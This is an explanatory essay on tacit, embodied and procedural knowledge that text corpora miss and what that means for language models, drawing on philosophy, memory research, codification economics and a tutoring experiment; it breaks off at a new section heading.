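# Tacit, embodied and procedural knowledge missing from text corpora

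## What does it mean for knowledge to be missing from text?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained on written material such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. But people have never written down much of what they know how to do. Surgeons, machinists and negotiators have skills they would struggle to describe in writing, and much of what a company or laboratory can do depends on habits that aren't recorded in its files. Philosophers, psychologists and management scholars have studied this unwritten competence for decades, calling it tacit, embodied or procedural knowledge. Its importance for AI depends on how much of it there is, how much a model can infer from text anyway, and whether people can record the rest or machines can learn it by practice.

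Breadmaking is a useful case, because researchers have tried hard to write it down. A recipe for French bread contains the weights of flour, water, salt and yeast, the mixing time and perhaps a target temperature for the dough. It does not contain the condition of one particular dough on one particular morning. A baker judges that by looking, pressing and pulling, and France has a standard procedure for the judgement. As Kansou, Della Valle and Ndiaye (2011), in *From Expert Knowledge to Qualitative Functions*, describe it, a trained baker scores the dough after each step for properties such as stickiness, elasticity and consistency. The scale has seven levels, from very insufficient through normal to very excessive. (Stickiness has only the upper half. Dough can be too sticky, but never insufficiently so.)

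Kansou and colleagues wanted software that could predict those scores from the settings of the mixer. They asked two baking technologists and a rheologist, a specialist in how materials flow and deform, to fill in tables showing how one variable affects another. One resulting rule was that flour with more than 12% protein makes the dough too firm, unless the water content is also slightly high. In 80 of 81 mixing situations, the software came within one level of the experts' predictions. This is successful codification, which means turning know-how into instructions, records or rules that others can use. But because the test compared the rules with experts' predictions, it gives no reason to think that a novice with the rules could tell a normal dough from a slightly excessive one, since "normal" means whatever a trained hand takes it to mean. *Harmonisation de langage métier et transfert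 de connaissances* (2014) describes bakers' terms as sometimes ambiguous and offers a glossary of 57 of them.

A better-known attempt ended in a dispute. Gourlay retells a story from the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi about a Japanese company whose first home bread machine made poor bread. A master baker could not tell the developers what they needed to know, so one of them became the baker's apprentice and noticed that the baker twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the company had built the baker's tacit knowledge into the machine. *The bread-making machine* (2007) tested that conclusion by making bread with and without such a machine and comparing the actions involved. The machine copied the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions, and people around it supplied the rest. Both accounts can be right about the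 twist, since one word could describe it once somebody had noticed it, while the rest of the skill stayed with the baker.

### What current models learn from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The developer assembles a very large collection of text, called a corpus, and breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns whatever helps it predict the text, including grammar, facts and the usual order of steps in a recipe. Knowledge that leaves no trace in the corpus cannot improve these predictions, so the model cannot learn it from pretraining on text.

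GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only this stage, according to teaching slides from UCLA Anderson. Calling a current model "trained on text" describes only part of its training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists text and images but no audio or video. The two summaries follow a European Union template that requires only broad size ranges, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so they don't allow precise comparisons.

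The totals for video also need careful reading, because video can enter training as text. OpenAI describes a text-producing model for which it used audiovisual material through captions, transcripts, metadata or related text. If a film of kneading enters training only as a transcript, the model gets what the baker said but not the movement of the hands.

Later stages of training add other sources. For office work in particular, OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also credits reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and the training procedure rewards success. These later stages account for a growing share of recent progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. A model can therefore acquire some abilities that nobody wrote down, if somebody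 demonstrates them or a computer can score the attempts.

### Four overlapping terms

Know-how is the ability to do something, as distinct from knowing that something is true. Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, whether or not they could. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to carry out a task. Embodied skill is competence that depends on perceiving and moving with a body.

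People often use these terms interchangeably, which nearly works in the baker's case but not in others. Touch-typing is procedural and embodied. Any manual has a chart of the keyboard, but studying it does not make someone a typist. An experienced negotiator who senses that the other side will settle if given a day to think has tacit knowledge, but it is hardly a bodily skill, since the whole exchange might take place by email. A written recipe is procedural and entirely explicit.

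A corpus may contain plenty of tacit knowledge that nobody has stated in it. Grammar is an example. Native speakers follow rules of their language that they cannot state, and *Dancing with Deer* (2025) calls this tacit linguistic knowledge, as opposed to the ability to name and label constructions. These rules shape every sentence people write, and language models learned to follow them from text alone. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats natural language understanding as a clear case of tacit knowledge that AI systems have acquired, but leaves open whether current methods could capture every kind.

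Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that skilled action shows something other than a grasp of facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, hold that it always involves knowledge of facts, some of which the skilled person cannot put into words. They describe a punch-drunk boxer who is expert at fighting left-handers but cannot give a useful account of how. The boxer can still swing a fist and say "this is how". Stanley and Krakauer take this to show that the boundary between what can and cannot be said is vague. The boundary is sharper for a text corpus, which can preserve the boxer's words but not the swing that gave them meaning.

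### The patient H.M.

The classic evidence that memory for skills can be separate from memory for facts comes from Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this awkward at first and improve with practice.

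H.M. improved too. According to Milner's own account (AAAS, 2013), he learned at a normal rate, but on the last trial he had no idea that he had done the task before. He practiced for 30 trials over three days, according to Atlantic OER's *Introduction to Memory*. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that he kept the skill for a year. They also found that other patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did and carried the skill over to a new pattern.

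Work of this kind led psychologists to divide long-term memory in two. Declarative memory holds facts and events that a person can consciously recall. Nondeclarative memory, which includes motor skill, affects performance without conscious recall. The two depend on different brain systems. Squire (2020), in *Larry R. Squire*, traces this distinction to early work with a student, Neal Cohen. Psychologists use "procedural memory" to mean one part of nondeclarative memory, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "procedural". A cook who has memorised a recipe knows a procedure, but holds it in declarative memory.

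Stanley and Krakauer think scientists have concluded too much from H.M.'s case. In every session somebody told him what to do, and he used the instructions before he forgot them. They cite a later experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools with no obvious purpose. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if the experimenters explained the tools again each time. Stanley and Krakauer therefore split motor skill into knowledge of which action to choose and "motor acuity", the smoothness and precision that practice gives to the chosen action. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that in healthy people the automatic process that corrects movements makes mirror-reversed performance worse at first, which leaves it unclear how H.M. managed the mirror task.

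The objection is a good one, but it doesn't overturn the central finding that practice can produce a lasting improvement the learner cannot report. It also shows that text is good at conveying how to choose the right action, since a coach can explain this and many books do. Text is much weaker at conveying acuity, which comes from repetition. A model trained on every tennis manual has part of the skill of tennis, but lacks the acuity that players get from hitting thousands of serves.

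### Four ways of being missing

Some knowledge is missing because nobody ever recorded it, such as the exact resistance at which a baker decides that dough has been kneaded enough. The reasons for many expert decisions are also unrecorded, but the decisions themselves are often recorded. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses such records by having models study what experts did and put into words the knowledge behind it.

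Some knowledge is recorded in a form other than text, such as a film of a baker shaping loaves or the force readings from a mixer. Whether it is missing from the training data depends on the model and on whether the developer used the film or only its transcript.

Other knowledge is written down but missing from the corpora because it is private, secret or undigitised, such as a bakery's handwritten formula book. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their web crawlers do not get past paywalls or passwords. Developers can still bring some of this material into the corpora, though. Anthropic lists acquired physical texts among its sources, and OpenAI has partnerships that can include archives closed to the public.

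Lastly, a text may be in the corpus without the model having learned what is in it. This is hard to establish because a model may have learned something that it fails to produce when asked. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) separates a model's explicit knowledge, which is roughly what it gives in reply to a question, from its implicit knowledge, which covers every question that an algorithm with a fixed amount of computation could answer using the probabilities the model assigns to text. For example, a model might assign a much higher probability to a true sentence about gluten than to a false one and still answer a question about the same fact incorrectly. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't learn the fact in training.

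This fourfold division sorts knowledge by why it is missing. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, sort it by how a model could reach it. Knowledge inside the model's weights is either direct, available at once (the capital of France), or deliberative, available after some intermediate reasoning (a short sum). Knowledge outside the weights falls into three classes:

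- documentary knowledge is in texts that a search tool can find, such as the current rules for coding a diagnosis;
- institutional knowledge is in the minds of experts who have not written it down, such as who in a company can get a new product approved;
- experimental knowledge is in no accessible document and no expert's mind, so that only a new experiment could supply it.

They call everything else inaccessible. An item's category depends on the model. For example, the symptoms of heart disease are documentary for a model with little medical training and direct or deliberative for one with more.

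They built a method for a model that must diagnose a patient in a simulated clinic and can reason further, look something up, question the patient or order a test. At each step the method picks the candidate action *a* with the highest value of EIG(*a*) − λ*c*(*a*). EIG, the expected information gain, is how much the action should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, *c* is the action's cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Reasoning for longer may have a much lower cost than finding the right expert, so they care more about how to get a piece of knowledge than about why it is missing.

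| Why the knowledge is missing | Place in the scheme of Cooper and colleagues | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Institutional, if an expert can answer the question | Interviews, observation, practice |
| Recorded, but not as text | No clear place, since documentary knowledge means text | Training on the recording itself |
| Written, but outside the corpora | Documentary if a search tool can reach it; otherwise institutional or inaccessible | Licences, scanning, permission |
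| In the corpora, but not learned | Documentary; deliberative if the model only needs to reason | Search, better training, longer reasoning |

The baker's touch fits the scheme badly. A model can get institutional knowledge by asking, but the master baker could not explain the touch. It is also not experimental knowledge as Cooper and colleagues define it, because a human expert already has it. The developer in the bread-machine story learned it by working alongside the baker long enough to see the twist, and the scheme has no class for knowledge acquired that way.

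### What passes on and what dies

Knowledge can be missing from every corpus and still be in no danger of disappearing. The cultural stock is everything people have learned that passes from one generation to the next, whether through writing or by other means. In 2022 UNESCO added the craft and culture of the baguette to its list of humanity's intangible heritage. Boutonnier (2025) notes in *Breads* that this recognition extends from millers and cereal growers to bakery employees and apprentices. People learn much of that craft from one another at the bench.

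Each person learns a great deal that is never passed on. A baker knows which corner of their own oven runs hot and has fine control of their own wrists. The amnesic patient H.M. learned mirror tracing, and that skill was lost when he died in 2008. Each generation of apprentices gets exercises, corrections and a standard to aim at from its masters, but has to spend years developing its own acuity.

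How much knowledge is unwritten matters to a dispute over whether AI ability could jump suddenly. Some AI safety researchers predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden and general rise in ability that outpaces the methods for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. They cite the rise of humans as a precedent. Quintin Pope replies that humans pulled ahead because culture began to accumulate, and that AI training already includes this gain. If much knowledge never reached the corpora, a system that found a quick way to collect it might still make a large gain of that kind. There is far less room for a jump if the missing knowledge can be learned only through slow practice.

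## Why do people know more than they write down?

The reason people never wrote the missing knowledge down partly determines whether anyone could collect it quickly. If people cannot put a skill into words at all, interviewing them will not get it into a corpus. If they could describe it but have never had a good reason to, somebody with more money or better tools might still get it recorded. Philosophers have argued mainly about what words can convey, and economists about what it costs to write things down.

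### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), originally a lecture given in November 1945, Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that acting intelligently means first considering the right facts or rules and then acting on them.

If that view were correct, no intelligent act could ever begin. A good chess move would require the player to consider a suitable maxim first, but people can consider maxims well or badly. A player may think of one irrelevant to the position, or think of a good one too late. The considering would therefore have to be intelligent too, so it would need an earlier act of considering, which would need another before that. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody has any money, so nobody can borrow any.

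The same problem arises when someone has to apply a rule. Ryle borrowed an example from Lewis Carroll in which a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still does not see it. More truths of this sort will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference. Similarly, a bad chess player could memorise every rule and tactical tip a good player can think of and still play badly. Ryle wrote, "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." By discipline he meant exercises that a teacher corrects, with examples and advice.

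Ryle repeated the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which made it famous. There he added that people learn skills gradually but facts relatively suddenly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts.

Skill can still be described. Ryle thought it always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and gave cookery books and Aristotle's logic as examples. Such writings help learners, but Ryle claimed that knowing everything in them does not amount to having the skill.

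The bad chess player in Ryle's example receives only advice, but a text corpus also contains performances, such as complete chess games, proofs and legal arguments. During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token and the training procedure corrects it, which is more like a corrected exercise than like instruction in truths. Ryle also remarked that a sharp pupil may argue well without ever having heard of formal logic. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone can learn to swim by reading about it, but not a reason to doubt that a model can learn to argue from text.

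### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Ryle's view prevailed among philosophers for decades. Stanley and Williamson rejected it in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing, about some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that the regress depends on a false premise. Only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose is using know-how, but a clumsy person who trips is not. People also use facts without intentionally considering them. A driver who brakes at a red light doesn't first set out to consider the fact that the light is red. If considering a fact needn't be intentional, it needn't take any know-how, and the regress stops at the first step.

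The philosopher Brian Weatherson has tried to revive the regress argument. He argues that people can use what they know intelligently or stupidly even without intending to. For example, the maxim that comes to mind may or may not fit the situation. If using a fact intelligently always takes know-how, the regress returns. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view have replies to this too, so the regress alone is unlikely to settle whether know-how is factual knowledge.

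Swimming is a harder case for Stanley and Williamson. An instructor points to somebody in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but the beginner still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the fact only as a spectator, whereas a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly the form that guides the swimmer's own movements. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem. Other critics object that the phrase assumes the know-how it should explain.

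Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea of representing a task practically by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that the machine can already perform. Likewise, a person who represents a task practically has broken it into parts they can already carry out.

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) claims that know-how can be written down. It describes an algorithm as know-how, and program code as the first medium in which the machine that reads written know-how also executes it. This seems right for a sorting algorithm, whose code works because the machine can already execute every instruction in it. A master baker can likewise follow the instruction "Knead until elastic", but a novice cannot, and breaking it into smaller steps helps only if the steps eventually reach something the novice can do.

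Defenders of the view that know-how is factual mostly don't conclude that books can convey it. They compare know-how to what an eyewitness knows from seeing a murder, which a listener does not acquire just by hearing the prosecutor's account. They and their opponents disagree about what a skill is, but both can accept that describing a skill is often not enough to pass it on.

Stanley and Williamson differ from Ryle over people who can explain a performance but cannot produce it. They think a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt without being able to perform it. For Ryle, knowing how to advise and knowing how to act are separate skills, and either can exist without the other. Language models make such cases common. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), which draws on two domains, concludes that knowing-that and knowing-how systematically diverge in these systems.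 A craftsman who cannot explain a skill usually says nothing, but a model produces a fluent explanation whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model's good written account of a procedure is therefore weak evidence that it could carry out the procedure.

### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell," a sentence widely quoted in this field. His best-known example is riding a bicycle.

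A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers toward that side. In his earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve they steer is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. The physics of a steady turn gives the same relation:

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*)

Here *r* is the radius of the curve, *v* the speed, *θ* the angle of lean from the vertical and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A cyclist who leans five degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius falls to about 7 metres.

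Nobody learns to ride from this formula. Riders don't know their lean in degrees, and it changes before they could finish the calculation. The formula gives a turning radius, which doesn't tell them how hard to push the handlebars. It also describes a steady turn, while beginners mostly struggle with wobbling. Experienced cyclists don't need it either. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that someone may be entirely wrong about how they balance and still cycle happily.

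Polanyi also thought that skilled people attend to the result of what they are doing and rely on the details without focusing on them. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball will miss the stroke, and Polanyi thought that anyone who focused completely on the elements of a skill would be unable to perform it. He granted that motion studies can identify some of these elements, and that this may help in training. But learners still have to discover how to put the elements together, which their teacher is unable to explain fully in words.

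Polanyi extended the argument from movement to recognition. British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness of a suspect, but the likeness was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

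The Fuchs story suggests that Polanyi's slogan is a limited guide to what AI systems will lack. Fuchs could not have described what he recognised, but a camera recorded it. Software now learns to identify faces from images, without anybody first describing the features in words. Similarly, Polanyi could state a rule for riding a bicycle that cyclists themselves couldn't. Both cases concern what the skilled person can say, and leave open what an observer could say or a machine could learn from a recording.

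### Collins's three kinds

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people relate to one another. A company may keep a process secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to be told. Collins's own study of scientists trying to build a laser from published papers is partly an example. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues, 2026) gives more everyday ones. A recipe that says to whisk the eggs until stiff peaks form doesn't mention using only the whites, and the instruction "Tighten the screws" doesn't mention a screwdriver that fits them. Anyone could write these things down, but writers leave them out because most readers know them. Lamazzi and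 colleagues used language models to infer unstated tools and warnings from transcripts of repair videos, with a justification and a confidence score for each addition. They treat force, timing and alignment separately, as embodied know-how.

Somatic tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Collins, like Polanyi, used the example of balancing on a bicycle, but he drew a different lesson from it. The physics can be fully explained in principle, but people can't calculate fast enough to use it while riding. A rider with a much faster brain could follow the rules much as people follow instructions for assembling furniture. On this view, a machine need not share the human limitation.

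Riding the same bicycle through traffic takes what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. The cyclist has to judge whether a driver's glance means "go ahead", and how much room people in this city expect one another to leave. The knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living in it. A rulebook would soon be out of date, and its readers would still face Ryle's problem of knowing when each rule applies. Collins thought collective tacit knowledge would be the hardest kind for machines to acquire.

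Language complicates that prediction. Knowing what sounds rude or old-fashioned to other speakers is collective knowledge, yet current models have learned a great deal of it from text that people wrote for other purposes. Traffic manners leave fewer written traces. A machine's ability to pick up a community's habits may depend less on how tacit those habits are than on whether the community conducts its business in writing.

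### The cost of writing things down

In 2000 the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that researchers had begun to call knowledge tacit too readily. They thought most unwritten knowledge could be codified, but that people leave it unwritten because codifying it costs more than it returns.

Suppose a bakery's best employee could write a good guide to shaping loaves in 200 hours, and the guide would save each new apprentice 10 hours. A bakery that trains two apprentices a year would need ten years to recover the time, while a chain that trains 100 a year would recover it in about ten weeks. The baker's knowledge is the same in both cases, so finding a guide at the chain and none at the bakery wouldn't show that the bakery's craft was harder to put into words.

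Documenting a technique takes work beyond the writing itself. People may first have to agree on terms and measurements, as French bakers did when they created a scale for dough, and someone then has to keep the document current. People have the least incentive to do this work when techniques change quickly or only a few people need them. Employees can also be reluctant to write down everything they know because doing so may make them easier to replace.

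Cowan and colleagues also described a case in which the members of a group once learned from a manual but now work without opening it. A visitor who sees no manual, and hears nobody refer to one, may conclude that the group's shared knowledge was never written down. A model trained on the manual might capture more of that knowledge than the visitor would expect.

This account suggests that unwritten knowledge could become easier to record, because the cost of recording it can fall. A model that can interview employees and draft a guide lowers that cost, and one that answers questions from the guide can raise the return, because many more people benefit. But the economists' argument is difficult to test, since a defender can always say that any skill still unwritten would cost too much to write down. The argument is most convincing where novices have succeeded by using knowledge that was once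 unwritten. It is less convincing for balancing on a bicycle, because people have written the rule down and it did not help.

### What experts leave out

Experts leave things out even when they are trying to give a full account, so the effort of writing things down doesn't explain every omission. Psychologists developed cognitive task analysis to draw out what experts omit. An interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks, at each point, what they notice, which options they consider and what would make them choose differently. The interviewer then compares and combines the accounts of several experts.

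The educational psychologist Richard Clark and colleagues compared surgeons' own accounts of how to perform a procedure with a fuller list of steps and decisions drawn from structured interviews. The unaided accounts left out much of what was on the list. Surgeons were more likely to say what they did than how they did it, and they often skipped the decisions about when to do it. Structured questions recovered some of the missing material. Clark's explanation is that practice makes steps automatic, so experts stop noticing them.

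The surgeons could evidently describe what the questions recovered. But the fuller list also came from surgeons' descriptions. If none of them could describe how much tension to put on a stitch, for example, that knowledge would be missing from both the list and the unaided accounts, and the comparison would not count it as an omission. Studies of this design can show that experts say less than they could, but not how much would remain unsaid after the best possible interview.

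AI researchers had met the problem decades earlier. The dominant approach in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applied rules of the form "if this, then that". Developers wrote the rules from interviews with human specialists. The software that predicted bakers' scores for dough works broadly this way, and its success is typical of what the approach could do in a narrow domain. Expert systems failed as a general route to AI. Specialists struggled to state what they relied on, and the programs could go badly wrong in cases their rules did not cover.

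That failure has more than one explanation. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that rules could capture only the shallowest layer of expertise, and that more effort would not have captured the rest. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* also cites experts' limited ability to verbalise their reasoning, but adds the work of collecting and organising what they do say, and the risk that the result is out of date before anyone can use it. The history of expert systems fits both explanations, because a project that ran out of money with questions still to ask the experts would look much the same from outside as one that had reached the limit of what they could say.

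### Is some of it impossible to state?

Cheng nonetheless argues that tacit knowledge is impossible in principle to write down. His example is Cook Ding, a skilled butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The right angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard the butcher pressed a moment earlier. Every variable affects the others, and all of them change continuously. Cheng thinks that rules made of separate conditions cannot capture such a system, however many rules there are. He rejects Collins's view of the bicycle for the same reason. Better recording tools and faster computers would eventually make unwritten skill possible to write down if the only obstacle were the number of details, but not if the obstacle is structural.

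People write down continuous relations all the time, which weakens this argument. Polanyi's rule connects lean, speed and curvature in one line, and it holds at every speed. Engineers describe far more complicated systems with equations in which each variable depends on the others. A list of if-then rules is a poor way to describe Cook Ding's cutting, but there are other ways to write it down. Cheng also allows that language could in theory describe any phenomenon, given a thick enough manual, so the obstacle is a practical one. He says that such a description is impossible in practice because real expertise is continuous and has many dimensions, unlike a decision tree with its separate branches.

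His main argument is that no set of human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, and expert systems have proved weaker than language models. He concludes that a model's valuable abilities must lie in whatever the rules leave out. But the expert systems that proved weaker were the ones people managed to build. A complete set of rules for a large model would be enormously bigger, so their failure is little evidence that it can't exist.

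Even if Cheng is right, AI systems may still be able to acquire tacit knowledge. He thinks language models succeeded because they store knowledge in continuous parameters and don't have to put it into words. A skill that no one can explain can still be learned from enough examples. Cheng thinks robots acquire dexterity in much this way, through imitation and trial and error.

### A test with math tutors

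*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, by Mina Cho and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, tests whether someone other than the expert can put the expert's knowledge into words. It uses 700 real online conversations between math tutors and pupils in first to fifth grade, each ending when the pupil makes a mistake. Earlier researchers had collected two replies to every mistake, one from the novice tutor in the conversation and one from an expert. They had also developed a three-step framework from a cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

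Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It produced a guide with eight steps. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without the conversations and another with them but limited to three steps, as in the experts' framework.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 mistakes that were not used to write the guides. In the second, 456 people with no math tutoring experience each studied one guide or none, then replied to five mistakes. In both studies, GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful and caring they were, and in the first also on how human they sounded.

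| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's guide, no conversations seen | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's guide, conversations seen, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's guide, conversations seen, free format | 0.72 | –0.09 |

In both studies, replies written with the free-format guide scored higher than those written with the experts' framework, by about a quarter of a point for GPT-4o and half a point for novices. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used the free-format guide scored about as well as the experts, although the estimate is too imprecise to show that they were equally good.

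Most of the advantage was in tone. Novices with the free-format guide wrote more caring replies than those with the experts' framework, but not significantly more useful ones. Tutors following the guide are meant to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of replies from novices who had it opened with something like "Good try". The experts had been able to put encouragement into words too, but only as one item in their framework's long list of options. The model made it prominent and turned it into an instruction that a beginner could follow. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from two university websites instead of the free-format guide, its overall scores were not significantly different, but its replies were less useful.

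GPT-4o scored the experts' own replies only about 0.04 points higher than the replies it wrote with no guide. Either expertise adds very little in this task, or the scores miss much of what experts contribute. Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of 40 replies tended to rank them as GPT-4o had, with a correlation of 0.71, but nobody measured whether the pupils learned more.

It is also unclear how much the model learned from the experts' behaviour. Seeing the conversations clearly helped GPT-4o. But when Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guides they wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the others. These models may have already learned enough about good tutoring in training. None of the guides written by Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, improved on having no guide.

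The experiment supports Cowan, David and Foray more than it supports Polanyi, because a model cheaply put into plain English useful advice that the interviews had failed to bring out clearly. Online tutoring is a favourable case, though, because the conversation contains nearly everything the tutor does. A model would first need a record of hand movements to do the same for a surgeon or a baker.

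## How large is the unwritten part?

Nobody has measured how much human knowledge is unwritten, although many people quote percentages. Mishra (2023), in *What is tacit knowledge?*, puts tacit knowledge at 80% of a company's knowledge. That article appears on the website of a firm that sells documentation software. In KMWorld's *The third place of knowledge management*, a columnist repeats a figure of 95% without knowing how it was calculated, but thinks it has "a ring of truth".

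Another popular statistic, that 90% of corporate memory exists on paper, points the opposite way. Speakers on document management used to credit it to a 1998 study by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. In *Have I Perpetuated an ECM Urban Legend?*, Mancini (2010) says he searched for the study and found many references to it but no copy. He offered a free year's membership of his trade association to anyone who could produce one.

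Knowledge has no unit, so no one can directly measure what percentage of it is unwritten. The best anyone can do is count something else, such as words or bytes, and ask how well it stands in for knowledge. Three estimates of this kind differ widely.

### Speech and text

In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues published the first measurements of how much people talk in a day. Their 396 participants, all college students, wore a recorder that switched on for short periods. The researchers estimated from these samples that participants spoke an average of 15,959 words a day. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, repeated the measurements with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. The average was 12,792 words a day, with a range from 62 to more than 124,000.

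If the whole world talks as much as this sample, the daily total is:

12,792 words × 8.2 billion people ≈ 105 trillion words

The usual source for the amount of written text is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). It estimates that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, based on how many results Google reported for 100 words of known frequency. With an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

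A token is about 0.8 English words, so a day's speech is about 131 trillion tokens. In about four days, people therefore speak as many words as the indexed web contains, or in one to 16 days if the interval is right. Comparing a year of talking with a year of writing is fairer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. A year of speech is roughly 100 to 270 times that.

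Four countries don't represent the world well, and a worldwide average would include babies, who don't talk. But the true average would have to be very far from 12,792 to change the conclusion that people say much more than they write.

Almost none of this speech reaches language models, according to *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, a 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website. Models learn from writing and from the scripted speech of film and television, where police dramas make up a quarter of prime-time programming. At least one startup offers to pay people to record their phone calls for AI training, but according to the essay, this is a niche idea that would raise serious privacy concerns on a large scale. Privacy also limits what researchers can share. Tidwell and colleagues cannot release the audio or transcripts of about 6,000 hours of recordings from their participants'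 everyday lives.

"Almost none" may be slightly too strong now that developers train on audio, since podcasts and interviews are often unscripted, but the amounts are still small. OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra lists more than a million hours of audio. At 160 words a minute, a million hours contains about 10 billion words, roughly as many as all people speak in eight seconds.

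The essay is mainly about bias in what survives, and its best example is Latin. Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin, including 70% of the surviving uses of the word for "republic", so readers can easily overestimate how much ordinary Romans cared about theirs. Similarly, a quarrel on social media leaves a permanent record, but the phone call that ends it usually doesn't, so a model may have been trained on millions of arguments and very few reconciliations.

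It is much less clear how much *knowledge* the missing speech contains. People spend a lot of it asking what's for dinner or repeating stories they have already told. Some of it is valuable, such as a master baker telling an apprentice "No, wetter than that", but a recording of those words is of little use to someone who can't see or feel the dough.

How children learn language is another reason not to measure knowledge by counting words. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated that people say at most about a million words a month around a child, or 60 million by the age of five. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens has more than 130,000 times as many words, yet five-year-olds speak fluently. Either children learn far more from each word than models do, or they learn a lot from things other than words.

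### What reaches a child's eyes

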